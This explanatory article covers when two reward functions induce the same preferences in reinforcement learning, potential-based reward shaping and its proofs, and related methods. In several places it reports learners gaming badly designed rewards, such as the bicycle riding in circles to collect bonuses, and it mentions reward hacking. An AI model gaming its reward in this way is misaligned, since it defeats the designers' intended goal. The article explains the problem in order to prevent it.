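# When two reward functions induce the same preferences but train differently

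## Reward functions, policies and four ways two rewards can agree

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it learns to act in ways that increase its reward. The reward function is the rule that determines this number. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs to play Go and the video game Dota 2, and AI companies use it to adjust language models after their initial training on text.

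A reward function ranks behaviours by how much reward they collect, and it supplies the numbers from which the learner updates. Two reward functions can produce the same ranking with different numbers. Suppose a robot has to cross a building to reach a door. One reward function gives 1 point at the door and nothing on the way. Another gives the same point, but also adds small rewards for steps towards the door and deducts them later, so that whole routes still rank in the same order. With the second function, the learner gets a signal at its first step as well as at the door. It may learn faster, or it may settle on a different route by the time training stops.

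### The basic concepts

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it by six parts:

- a finite set of states, the situations in which the learner can find itself;
- a finite set of actions;
- a transition distribution, which gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s;
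- a distribution over the states in which an episode can start;
- a reward function R(s, a, s'), which assigns a number to each step from s to s' by action a;
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there.

A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards multiplied by powers of the discount factor:

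G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

If γ is 0.9 and the rewards are 0, 0 and 10, the return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A trajectory with a reward of 8.5 at the first step and nothing later therefore ranks higher.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy can produce many trajectories because both the policy and the environment can involve chance. The policy's score, usually written J, is its expected return, which is the average return over those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. An optimal policy is one with the highest J, and there may be several.

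Three quantities break this score down by state. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If "left" has a Q-value of 4 and "right" a Q-value of 6, and the policy picks each half the time, the value of the state is 5 and the advantages are −1 and +1. Adding 100 to both Q-values would raise the value to 105 and leave the advantages unchanged.

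Learning algorithms fall into several families, and two of them matter most here. Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves the estimate some fraction of the way towards

r + γ · max Q(s', a')

which is the reward r that has just arrived plus the discounted best estimate at the next state. The learner mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. If it stores the estimates in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and shrinks its steps at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the Q-values of an optimal policy.

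Policy gradient methods change the policy's parameters directly, without using a table. They sample trajectories and raise the log-probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it, so on average the parameters move toward higher expected return. Most versions first subtract a baseline from the return, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. If the baseline is the value of the state, the difference is an estimate of the advantage. In both Q-learning and policy gradient methods, the updates depend on the reward's numerical values and not just on how it ranks outcomes, so two rewards with the same ranking can train differently.

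Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next word or word fragment, and a trajectory is a prompt with one full output. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers usually train a reward model, a network that scores outputs, on pairs of outputs in which people or other AI systems picked the better one. They then train the language model to raise its expected score, often by policy gradient and with a KL penalty for moving far from its starting point.

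The usual way of fitting a reward model to comparisons extracts more than a ranking from them. In the noise model that Skalse and colleagues analyse, the probability that a labeller picks one trajectory over another depends on the gap between their returns. In its simplest form, the labeller picks the better trajectory 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 1, and 88 per cent when it is 2. With unlimited data, the gaps can be calculated from these frequencies. This is possible only because the labeller makes mistakes, since noiseless comparisons would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real labellers may not err in that way. The gaps in a trained reward model may then partly reflect the assumed noise rather than the labellers' judgement.

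### Turner's question

In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) mainly studies why the optimal policies of most reward functions tend to keep options open. In an appendix, Turner also asks under what conditions training on two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order tends to yield similar policies (Question F.36).

Just before the question, Turner proves that if two rewards both rank one policy at least as high as another, then so does any sum of the two with non-negative weights. Rewards that share an order therefore come in continuous families, so a designer who cares only about the order has many rewards to choose from.

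After the question, Turner compares two ways to use that freedom. One is to multiply every reward by a positive number and add a constant. Turner writes that, for a fixed learning process with random starting networks, this change sometimes leaves the distribution of learned policies the same, barring numerical overflow, underflow or instability. The other is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each step from s to s', for some function Φ of states. The robot's advances and deductions were of this kind. Shaping often speeds up learning and changes which policies result from a fixed number of improvement steps. Both changes preserve the order of policies, yet in Turner's words "only shaping improves learning", and he ends by asking what the fundamental difference is.

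The remark comes with no proof or experiment, and the word "sometimes" matters. In the simplest form of policy gradient, multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies each update by ten, which has the same effect as a learning rate ten times higher. Whether the learned policies stay the same then depends on whether the algorithm rescales its updates. Question F.36 therefore cannot be answered without considering the learning algorithm as well as the reward functions.

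It also needs a definition of "similar learned policies". Training is random, because the starting network, the explored actions and the environment all vary from run to run, so the fair comparison is between distributions of results over many runs. Three measures are useful:

- speed, meaning the number of steps or samples before the policy reaches a set level of performance;
- the policy at a fixed budget, meaning what the learner does if training stops after, say, a million steps;
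- the policy in the limit, meaning what it does if training goes on until nothing changes.

Two rewards can differ on the first two of these measures and agree on the limit, as when Q-learning with a table reaches the same optimal policy under both but at very different speeds. The limit can also differ, even when both rewards order policies identically. Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness to the objective to keep the learner exploring. Skalse and colleagues show that changing the scale of the rewards can change which policy maximises return plus such a bonus. For example, with one state, two actions with rewards of 0 and 1, and a bonus of weight 1, the best policy under this objective takes the better action 73 per cent of the time. Doubling both rewards without changing the bonus raises this to 88 per cent.

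Comparing performance also requires a common scale, since 50 points under one reward may correspond to 5 under another. When two rewards order all policies the same way, a natural scale runs from 0 for the worst possible expected return to 1 for the best. The theorem below implies that a policy has the same score on this scale under both rewards. Two policies with the same score can still behave differently, and in some applications that difference matters, for instance when one of them gains its reward in ways that harm the intended goal (reward hacking).

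### Four kinds of agreement

"The same preferences" can mean at least four things, depending on what the reward has to rank.

The most demanding kind of agreement is for two rewards to rank every lottery over trajectories the same way. A lottery is a probability distribution, such as a 50 per cent chance of each of two trajectories, and a reward ranks lotteries by their expected return.

Two rewards may instead agree only on the ranking of single trajectories, not gambles over them. Such rewards are trajectory-order equivalent. For language models, this means that the two rewards rank the outputs to each prompt in the same order.

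Two rewards are policy-order equivalent in a given environment if they rank all policies the same way by expected return. This is the kind of agreement in Turner's question. The definition must specify the environment because a policy's expected return depends on the environment's transition probabilities.

Finally, two rewards are optimum-equivalent if they have the same set of optimal policies, whatever order they give to the rest.

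A small example distinguishes several of these kinds of agreement. Three outcomes have returns of 0, 1 and 3 under reward A, and 0, 2 and 3 under reward B, so both rewards rank them in the same order. A fair gamble between the worst and best outcomes has an expected return of 1.5 under either reward, which is better than getting the middle outcome for certain under A but worse under B.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
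|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Middle outcome | 1 | 2 |
| Best outcome | 3 | 3 |
| Fair gamble on worst and best | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Higher expected return | the gamble | the sure middle outcome |

So A and B are trajectory-order equivalent but rank lotteries differently. They also rank policies differently, even in a deterministic environment. Suppose a learner can choose among three actions, each of which leads to one outcome with certainty. A policy that always takes the middle action scores 1 under A and 2 under B, while a policy that tosses a coin between the best and worst actions scores 1.5 under both. The coin-tossing policy is therefore better under A and worse under B.

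In this environment A and B still share their optimal policy, which is always to take the best outcome. Their optimal policies can differ when an action's outcome is random. For example, instead of the three actions, the agent might have a safe action that leads to the middle outcome and a risky one that leads to the worst or the best with equal probability. The risky action is then optimal under A and the safe one under B. Skalse and colleagues conclude more generally that noiseless comparisons of trajectories are not enough to compute an optimal policy in a stochastic environment.

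The example also shows why agreement on lotteries is so strict. Under A, the middle outcome is worth as much as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability 1/3 and the worst otherwise. Under B, that probability is 2/3. The ranking of all lotteries fixes these probabilities, and they fix the relative size of the gaps between outcomes, so only the zero point and the unit can still be chosen freely. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result on expected utility. Skalse and colleagues show that in the sequential setting, only two kinds of change to the reward on steps that can occur preserve the ranking of lotteries. These are multiplication by a positive number and potential-based shaping with a function Φ that has the same value in every start state.

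Most of the implications between the four kinds follow quickly.

If two rewards rank all lotteries over trajectories the same way, they also agree in the other three senses. They rank single trajectories the same way, because a single trajectory is a lottery with one certain outcome. They also rank policies the same way, because a policy in a given environment produces a distribution over trajectories, so comparing two policies means comparing two lotteries. They therefore have the same optimal policies, the ones ranked highest.

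Two rewards that rank all policies the same way have the same optimal policies, but the converse fails. If three actions have rewards of 0, 1 and 3 under one function and 1, 0 and 3 under another, the best action is the same but the order of the other two is reversed. A less artificial case comes from Turner's recipe for changing a reward so that its optimal policies stay optimal under a different discount factor. In a four-state example, the recipe preserves the optimal policies but breaks a tie between two other policies, which both had an expected return of 0 under the original reward.

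Agreement on single trajectories does not generally imply agreement on policies, as rewards A and B show. The converse also fails, because two rewards can put trajectories that differ only by luck in different orders and still agree on policies, as in the shipping example below.

Suppose the environment has no randomness, so that each action has one certain result and every episode starts in the same state. Policy-order equivalence then implies agreement on all lotteries over the trajectories that can occur, which makes these two kinds of agreement the same. Trajectory-order equivalence is weaker, but it still determines the optimal policies, because a policy is optimal exactly when every trajectory it produces has the highest possible return. The four kinds can therefore be ordered by strength, with agreement on lotteries and policies the strongest, agreement on single trajectories next,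 and agreement on optimal policies the weakest.

Text generation comes close to this case, because adding a given word to a text always produces the same new text. Chance enters only through the choice of prompt and the model's own sampling. Two reward models that rank the outputs for every prompt the same way therefore have the same optimal policies, which always write a top-scoring output. To rank all policies the same way, the reward models must meet a stricter condition: for every prompt x and output y, the second score must equal c times the first plus b(x), where c is a positive constant shared by all prompts and b(x) can vary from prompt to prompt. Stretching the gaps between scores on mathematics prompts and compressing them on poetry prompts preserves the ranking of outputs for each prompt, but it can change which of two imperfect language models scores higher overall.

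Of the four kinds of agreement, optimum-equivalence is the loosest that involves policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe all the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies. Each state can be given any new value ψ(s), provided that the expected reward plus discounted next value equals ψ(s) for every optimal action and falls below ψ(s), by any amount, for every other action. An action that is slightly worse than the best may become disastrous, or a disastrous one may become almost as good as the best. With two states and three actions, there are 7 × 7 = 49 optimum-equivalence classes, one for each way to choose one or more optimal actions in each state, whereas there are uncountably many policy-order classes.

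This coarseness matters because a learner passes through many policies before it reaches an optimal one, and in large problems it may never reach one. Skalse and colleagues say it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just the optimal ones, because practical algorithms often fail to find the global optimum. Two rewards that share only their optimal policies may rank the other policies visited during training differently.

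### Which rewards order all policies alike

In the same paper, Skalse and colleagues left an exact description of policy-order equivalence to future work. Skalse and Abate (2023) supplied it in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, so its users need to know when an inferred reward is as good as the true one.

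The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the learner can reach every state. Two reward functions then order all policies alike exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and S'-redistribution. The last of these moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the expected reward of that action. Written as one formula, the condition is

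R₂(s, a, s') = c · R₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + D(s, a, s')

where c is a positive number, Φ is any function of states, and D is any function that averages to zero over the next states for every state and action.

"Exactly when" combines two claims. The first is that these changes preserve the order. This is easy to show for scaling and redistribution, and takes a short argument for shaping (in essence, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount). The second, which is harder to prove, is that no other change preserves the order. Skalse and Abate's proof goes as follows.

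1. For each policy, write down how often it can expect to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. This list of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure.
2. The expected return of the policy is the sum, over all states and actions, of the occupancy times the expected reward. For a fixed environment, expected return is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure.
3. The occupancy measures of all policies fill a solid region, with some thickness in every direction that the region spans. Two linear functions can order all points of such a region alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So J₂ = c · J₁ + b.
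4. It remains to find the rewards that shift every policy's expected return by the same constant. A count of dimensions shows that shaping and redistribution already account for all of them.

In step 4's count, for example, an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 expected rewards, one for each state-action pair. The occupancy measures span 10 × (4 − 1) = 30 dimensions. That leaves 10 dimensions in which the expected rewards can vary without changing the difference in expected return between any two policies, and potential functions on the 10 states account for all 10.

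Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a reward function that lies wholly in those leftover dimensions trivial, meaning that every policy has the same expected return under it. Constant rewards are trivial, and so are many that vary from step to step. Policy-order equivalence thus allows only two operations, changing the scale and adding a trivial reward.

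The theorem helps with Turner's question because it lists everything that can differ between two rewards that order all policies alike. If training on them goes differently, the cause must lie in the scale c, the potential Φ or the redistribution D. The theorem does not show how much each of these matters to a learner, because it does not refer to a learning algorithm.

### Moving reward between next states

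S'-redistribution is the least familiar of the three changes. Suppose that the action "ship the parcel" leads to arrival with probability 0.8 and to loss with probability 0.2. Here are three rewards for that step:

| | Arrival (0.8) | Loss (0.2) | Expected reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward P | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Reward Q | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Reward R | 0 | 40 | 8 | 16 |

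All three rewards order policies the same way, even R, which looks perverse because it rewards only lost parcels. A policy can choose whether to ship but cannot affect what happens afterwards, and shipping is worth 8 on average under each reward. But if nothing else differs, a trajectory with an arrival ranks above one with a loss under P, below it under R, and level with it under Q. Policy-order equivalence therefore does not imply trajectory-order equivalence. A labeller could tell P from R by comparing single deliveries, but not by seeing only which policies score higher.

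S'-redistribution also permits any change to the reward of steps that have zero probability. Both freedoms hold only for a particular set of transition probabilities, as Skalse and Abate show with a grid on which an agent can move up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right lands to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work in the same way. One reward gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to go right earns (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1 on average under the second reward, the same as under the first, and the averages match for every other action too. If the floor is dry, so that each action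 has its intended result, the first reward still favours going right, but the second favours going left.

The reversal can also occur outside grids. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two environments differ in their transition probabilities for some action in some state, a redistribution that makes no difference in one environment can give that action any expected reward in the other. So two rewards that are policy-order equivalent in a simulator may conflict in the real world, even if the simulator is only slightly inaccurate.

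Agreement on all lotteries avoids the problem. Skalse and Abate point out that rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and positive scaling order policies the same way under every set of transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same. The converse is not quite true. Suppose that only one action in one state gives a reward, which is 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to another. A second reward function swaps the two amounts. Both functions rank policies by the expected discounted number of times they take that action, so the order is the same in every environment. But no combination of scaling and shaping turns one function into the other.

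Designers can also rule out redistribution from the start by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action. Each action in a given state then has a single reward, so no reward can move between next states. In the parcel example, this forces the choice of reward Q.

That choice affects training because a learner receives the reward for the next state that actually occurs, not the expected reward. If we ignore what happens after the delivery and the learner estimates the value of shipping by averaging its rewards, one delivery is enough under Q. The standard error of the average takes 64 deliveries to fall to 0.5 under P, and 1,024 under R. Tabular Q-learning with suitably decreasing step sizes converges to 8 in all three cases, so the policy in the limit is the same. However, the speed of learning differs, and so can the policy learned with a fixed training budget. Suppose not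 shipping gives a certain reward of 7. After ten deliveries under R, there is about an 11 per cent chance that no parcel has been lost. In that case the average is 0, and a learner that stops there and acts on its average will choose not to ship.

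## Potential-based shaping and why it keeps the ranking of policies

When a task's own reward comes only at the end, designers often add bonuses for progress along the way. This is called reward shaping. A badly chosen bonus can change which behaviour is best. Potential-based shaping, one of the three changes in the theorem above, was developed in response to this problem.

### Bonuses that reward going in circles

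The standard example is a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride to a goal in 1998. They rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of states with no discounting. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal raises the reward for that move to +2, while a move back still gives −1. A step forward followed by a step back then earns 1 point, so an agent that repeats the two steps for long enough collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

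Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that do not come from a potential, the function Φ in the shaping term

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row the potentials of the first four states are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move between them earns −1 + 3 = 2, as before, but a backward move now earns −1 − 3 = −4. A forward move and a backward move together earn −2, the same as without any bonus.

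### The proof

A single trajectory through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on has return G under the base reward and G' under the shaped reward.

1. The shaped return is the base return plus the discounted shaping terms:
   G' = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …
2. Multiplying out the brackets gives
   G' = G − Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …
3. Every state between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs. After T steps only the two ends remain:
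   G' = G − Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)
4. If the trajectory never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed limits, the last term shrinks to zero. This leaves G' = G − Φ(s₀).
5. Averaging over all the trajectories that a policy can produce from state s gives V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Averaging over start states as well gives J' = J − b, where b is the average potential of the start states.

A policy does not affect where its episodes start, so b is the same for every policy. If one policy's expected return was 0.2 higher than another's before shaping, it is still 0.2 higher afterward. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of policies and the gaps between them. The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment. It does require the γ in the shaping term to equal the learner's discount factor, because otherwise the terms in step 2 do not cancel.

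The 1999 theorem itself concerns optimal policies. Klassen sets out its proof, which uses the Bellman equation, the equation that the optimal Q-values satisfy:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q(s', a')]

Here E is the average over next states, and the maximum is over the next action. The proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s') inside the average. The result is

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

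This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The optimal Q-values of the shaped task are therefore the original ones minus Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action does not change. Klassen adds that the same shift holds for the Q-values and values of any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Shaping also leaves every advantage unchanged, because Q(s, a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s).

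None of this determines how fast a learner improves, although Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that shaping affects some learners in the same way as changing their initial Q-values.

### A three-state corridor

A corridor has a start A, a middle B and a goal C, where the episode ends. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The potentials of A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and 0.

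| Step | Base reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |

The direct route from A to the goal has a base return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Its shaped return is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. The two are equal because Φ(A) is 0. A loop from A to B and back has a shaped return of 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.

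A plain bonus of 0.45 for stepping from A to B, with no later deduction, changes which policy is best. The direct route is then worth 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35. Walking back and forth between A and B forever earns 0.45 at every second step, which adds up to 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

Loops can still collect shaping reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the proof shows only that loops can't earn more of it than other policies do. Suppose that Φ(B) is −0.5 instead of 0.5 and the learner starts in B. A round trip to A then earns 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.095 in shaping reward, and endless round trips earn 0.095 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.5. Going straight to the goal in one step also earns 0.5.

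Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare shaping to moving a weight up a hill. The energy needed depends on the heights of the two end points and not on the path between them, and the total of the shaping terms has the same property once discounting is taken into account. One can therefore check a proposed bonus by comparing its discounted totals on two two-step routes with the same start and end. A potential-based bonus must have the same total on both, so a single mismatch shows that the bonus does not come from a potential. If any two steps out of a state can always rejoin one step later, agreement on all such pairs of routes proves that the bonus comes from a potential.

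### The converse

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus F that is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some base reward for which adding F makes a suboptimal policy optimal. A designer who knows nothing about the dynamics or the base reward can therefore safely add only potential-based terms. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe.

Bonuses that are not potential-based can still be harmless. In the corridor, an extra 0.1 for entering the goal leaves the best policy unchanged, since going there was already best. But if entering the goal had a base reward of −0.05, the same bonus would make the agent prefer a step it should avoid.

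The converse holds only if the base reward is unknown. In the earlier example of two rewards that swap 1 and 0.5 between next states, their difference is not a shaping term, yet adding it to the first reward is harmless in every environment. Adding the same difference to a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies tie, would make some policies better than others.

The converse follows from a proof by Jenner and colleagues that a bonus must come from a potential if it has the same total on all infinite routes out of each state. Any other bonus has different totals on two routes from some state, say 0.3 apart. If the learner can choose between these routes, and the total base reward is 0.1 higher on the one with the smaller bonus, adding the bonus reverses the choice.

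The 1999 version assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so a step might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know more. Someone programming a robot for a grid may not know where the walls are, but does know that the robot cannot jump across the room. Jenner and colleagues show that the converse still holds with this kind of partial knowledge, provided that whenever two different next states are possible from a state, different actions could lead to them. But if the transition probabilities are known exactly, redistributing reward between next states is also safe.

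### Terminal states and time limits

Step 4 of the proof assumes that trajectories never end. In practice, most training uses episodes that do end, which leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T). This term depends on where and when the episode ends, and the policy can influence both.

Suppose the corridor has a side door at A that ends the episode with a reward of 0.5, while going to the goal is worth 0.9. If a designer gives the far side of the door a potential of 1, the shaping term adds 0.9 to the reward for leaving. Leaving by the door is then worth 1.4, so it ranks above going to the goal.

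In the infinite version of the task, the learner would stay behind the door forever and lose (1 − γ)Φ = 0.1 at each further step. These losses would exactly cancel the gain, but a training program that stops the episode at the door never subtracts them.

The usual fix is to set Φ to zero at every terminal state, and Skalse and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a potential. Giving all terminal states the same non-zero value is not enough when γ is below 1, because that value is discounted less when the episode ends earlier. With a potential of 5 at both exits, the door has a return of 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, while the goal has only 0.9 + 4.05 = 4.95.

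Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that violating this condition changes the solution the learner reaches, though Klassen's account of the 1999 theorem already includes the condition for undiscounted tasks. The condition is easy to overlook when a neural network supplies the potential, because training does not by itself make the network's output zero at the end of an episode. The program has to set it to zero.

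Time limits cause the same problem in ordinary states. Suppose the corridor task lasts one step, and waiting in A earns 0.1 while walking to B earns nothing. Waiting is better, but the shaping term adds 0.45 to walking and nothing to waiting, so walking looks better. Setting the potential to zero at the final step, whatever the state, removes the error.

That repair is right when the time limit is part of the task. Some training programs instead cut a longer task into pieces and add the learner's estimate of the value that would have followed each piece. Under the shaped reward, an accurate estimate already contains the missing −Φ(s_T), so the proof holds without the repair.

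### Potentials that change during training

A fixed potential has to come from knowledge the designer already had. Many methods instead revise Φ as the learner gathers experience, for example from its latest value estimates. The cancellation in step 3 then works only if the learner loses the same potential when it leaves a state as it gained when it arrived there.

Suppose Φ(B) rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the learner is in B. If the program uses the old potential for the whole step into B and the new one for the whole step out, the rewards are 0.45 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The return is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.63 instead of 0.9, so the revision penalises the learner for being in B when the potential changed.

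Devlin and Kudenko (2012) found the repair. They evaluate each state with the potential in force when the learner is there:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s)

The step into B now earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the return is 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.9 again. In general, every return shifts by −Φ₀(s₀), the first version's potential at the start state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This requires the potentials to stay within fixed limits and, in tasks that end, to be zero at the end.

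Bahrpeyma's review identifies two ways in which modern training can break this result. One involves replay, in which the learner stores past steps and trains on them again later. If the program recomputes the potential of the arrival state with the newest Φ but keeps the old value for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the newest Φ restores a valid shaping term, but each revision of Φ then gives the learner a new problem with different Q-values. These problems all have the original optimal policies, but the theorem does not establish whether a learner can cope with the changing Q-values.

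The other difficulty arises when Φ is computed from the learner's own parameters, and so depends on the entire training history. The cancellation then holds only in an enlarged problem whose states include the learner, and Bahrpeyma warns that cancellation there does not establish invariance in the original task. A potential that changes on a schedule fixed in advance avoids this difficulty, because time can count as part of the state.

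A weaker guarantee holds for some potentials that depend on the learner's history. Bahrpeyma reports a result by Lidayan and colleagues (2025) for potentials that only rise during training and never pass a fixed limit. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and after that it can give any policy only a negligible advantage. For any margin, however small, there is a point in training after which the best policy under the shaped reward is within that margin of the optimum under the original reward.

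### Potentials that depend on actions

A designer who wants to recommend actions as well as states can use a potential Φ(s, a). The shaping terms still cancel when summed, except for −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the learner's choice of a₀. Each Q-value falls by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state.

In the corridor, going forward from A has a Q-value of 0.9, and waiting one step first has 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Suppose the designer recommends going forward by giving it a potential of 0.5 and waiting a potential of 0. The shaped Q-values are then 0.4 and 0.81, so a learner that picks the larger one waits, against the advice. Adding the potential back before comparing actions restores 0.9 and 0.81. This works for methods that keep Q-values, but a policy gradient method that trains directly on the shaped reward has no Q-values to correct.

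Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) later proposed a way to turn any bonus on states and actions into a potential, but Behboudian and colleagues (2022) showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy. Behboudian's group instead proposed shrinking the bonus to zero before training ends. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount this work in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*.

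The question matters most for novelty bonuses, which reward the learner for reaching unfamiliar situations. These bonuses depend on everything the learner has seen, and they can distort its behaviour. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare, learners with a novelty bonus tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls". Two methods from 2024 give the learner these bonuses and subtract them later. One subtracts them all at the last step of the episode, and the other subtracts each after a chosen delay. To cancel a bonus exactly, the deduction must grow by a factor of 1/γ for every step of delay.

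Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in Montezuma's Revenge, where the growing deductions were a serious weakness. With γ at 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus from the first step leads to a deduction about 23,000 times as large at the end. The method that makes all its deductions at the end of the episode never scored a point, though they ran each version of it only once. The delayed method worked best with a delay of a single step and still did worse than the plain novelty bonus. Shrinking the bonus to zero worked well at first, but performance fell as the bonus neared zero halfway through training.

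The paper's method, ADOPS, does not use the potential form. It separately estimates the value from the task and the value from the bonus.

- If an action is worse than the current policy's average by the task reward alone, but the bonus would make it look as good or better, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse.
- If an action is at least as good as the average by the task reward, but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus until the action looks equal.
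- Otherwise the bonus stays as it was.

This does not contradict the converse, because ADOPS adjusts its bonus to the learner's estimates of the base reward and the dynamics. The guarantee is also weaker than that of potential-based shaping. Forbes and colleagues prove that ADOPS preserves the set of optimal policies, so the shaped reward is optimum-equivalent to the original, but the ranking of suboptimal policies may change. The proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that would clearly improve if one action in one state were changed.

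In the experiment, all versions of ADOPS beat the earlier corrections. A version that phases in the adjustment during training, as the value estimates become more reliable, also beat the plain novelty bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). The evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one game and one kind of bonus.

### The advantage as a shaped reward

One choice of potential makes the task trivial. Let Φ(s) be V*(s), the value of state s under an optimal policy. The expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is then

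E[R(s, a, s') + γV*(s')] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

which is the advantage of the action under an optimal policy. It is zero for the best action and negative for all worse ones. In the corridor, V* is 0.9 at A, 1 at B and 0 at the goal.

| Action | Base reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |
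| Go from B to the goal | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

Under the base reward, waiting and walking at A earn the same immediate reward, so a learner has to discover that walking leads to the goal two steps later. The shaped reward gives the best action in each state the highest immediate reward, so the learner doesn't need to plan ahead. When next states are random, a single shaped reward can be higher or lower than the advantage, but it equals the advantage on average.

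Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how shaping with the value function of any policy turns the expected reward into that policy's advantage. Shaping with an optimal policy's value function gives what they call the normal form, in which the highest reward in every state is 0. For fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, each family of rewards related by shaping contains exactly one normal form. Every reward on states and actions therefore splits into the normal form, which determines the ranking of policies, and the optimal value function V*, which can be changed arbitrarily by shaping. A unique representative of this kind is also useful for comparing two rewards while ignoring differences due to shaping.

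Anyone who knows V* has already solved the task, so Mustafin and collaborators, in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (2024), approach the normal form gradually, by adjusting the rewards instead of computing values. They also bound the loss from stopping early. If no reward is positive and the best immediate reward in every state is at least −0.01, a policy that always takes the action with the best immediate reward falls short of the optimum by at most 0.01 / (1 − γ), which is 0.1 when γ is 0.9.

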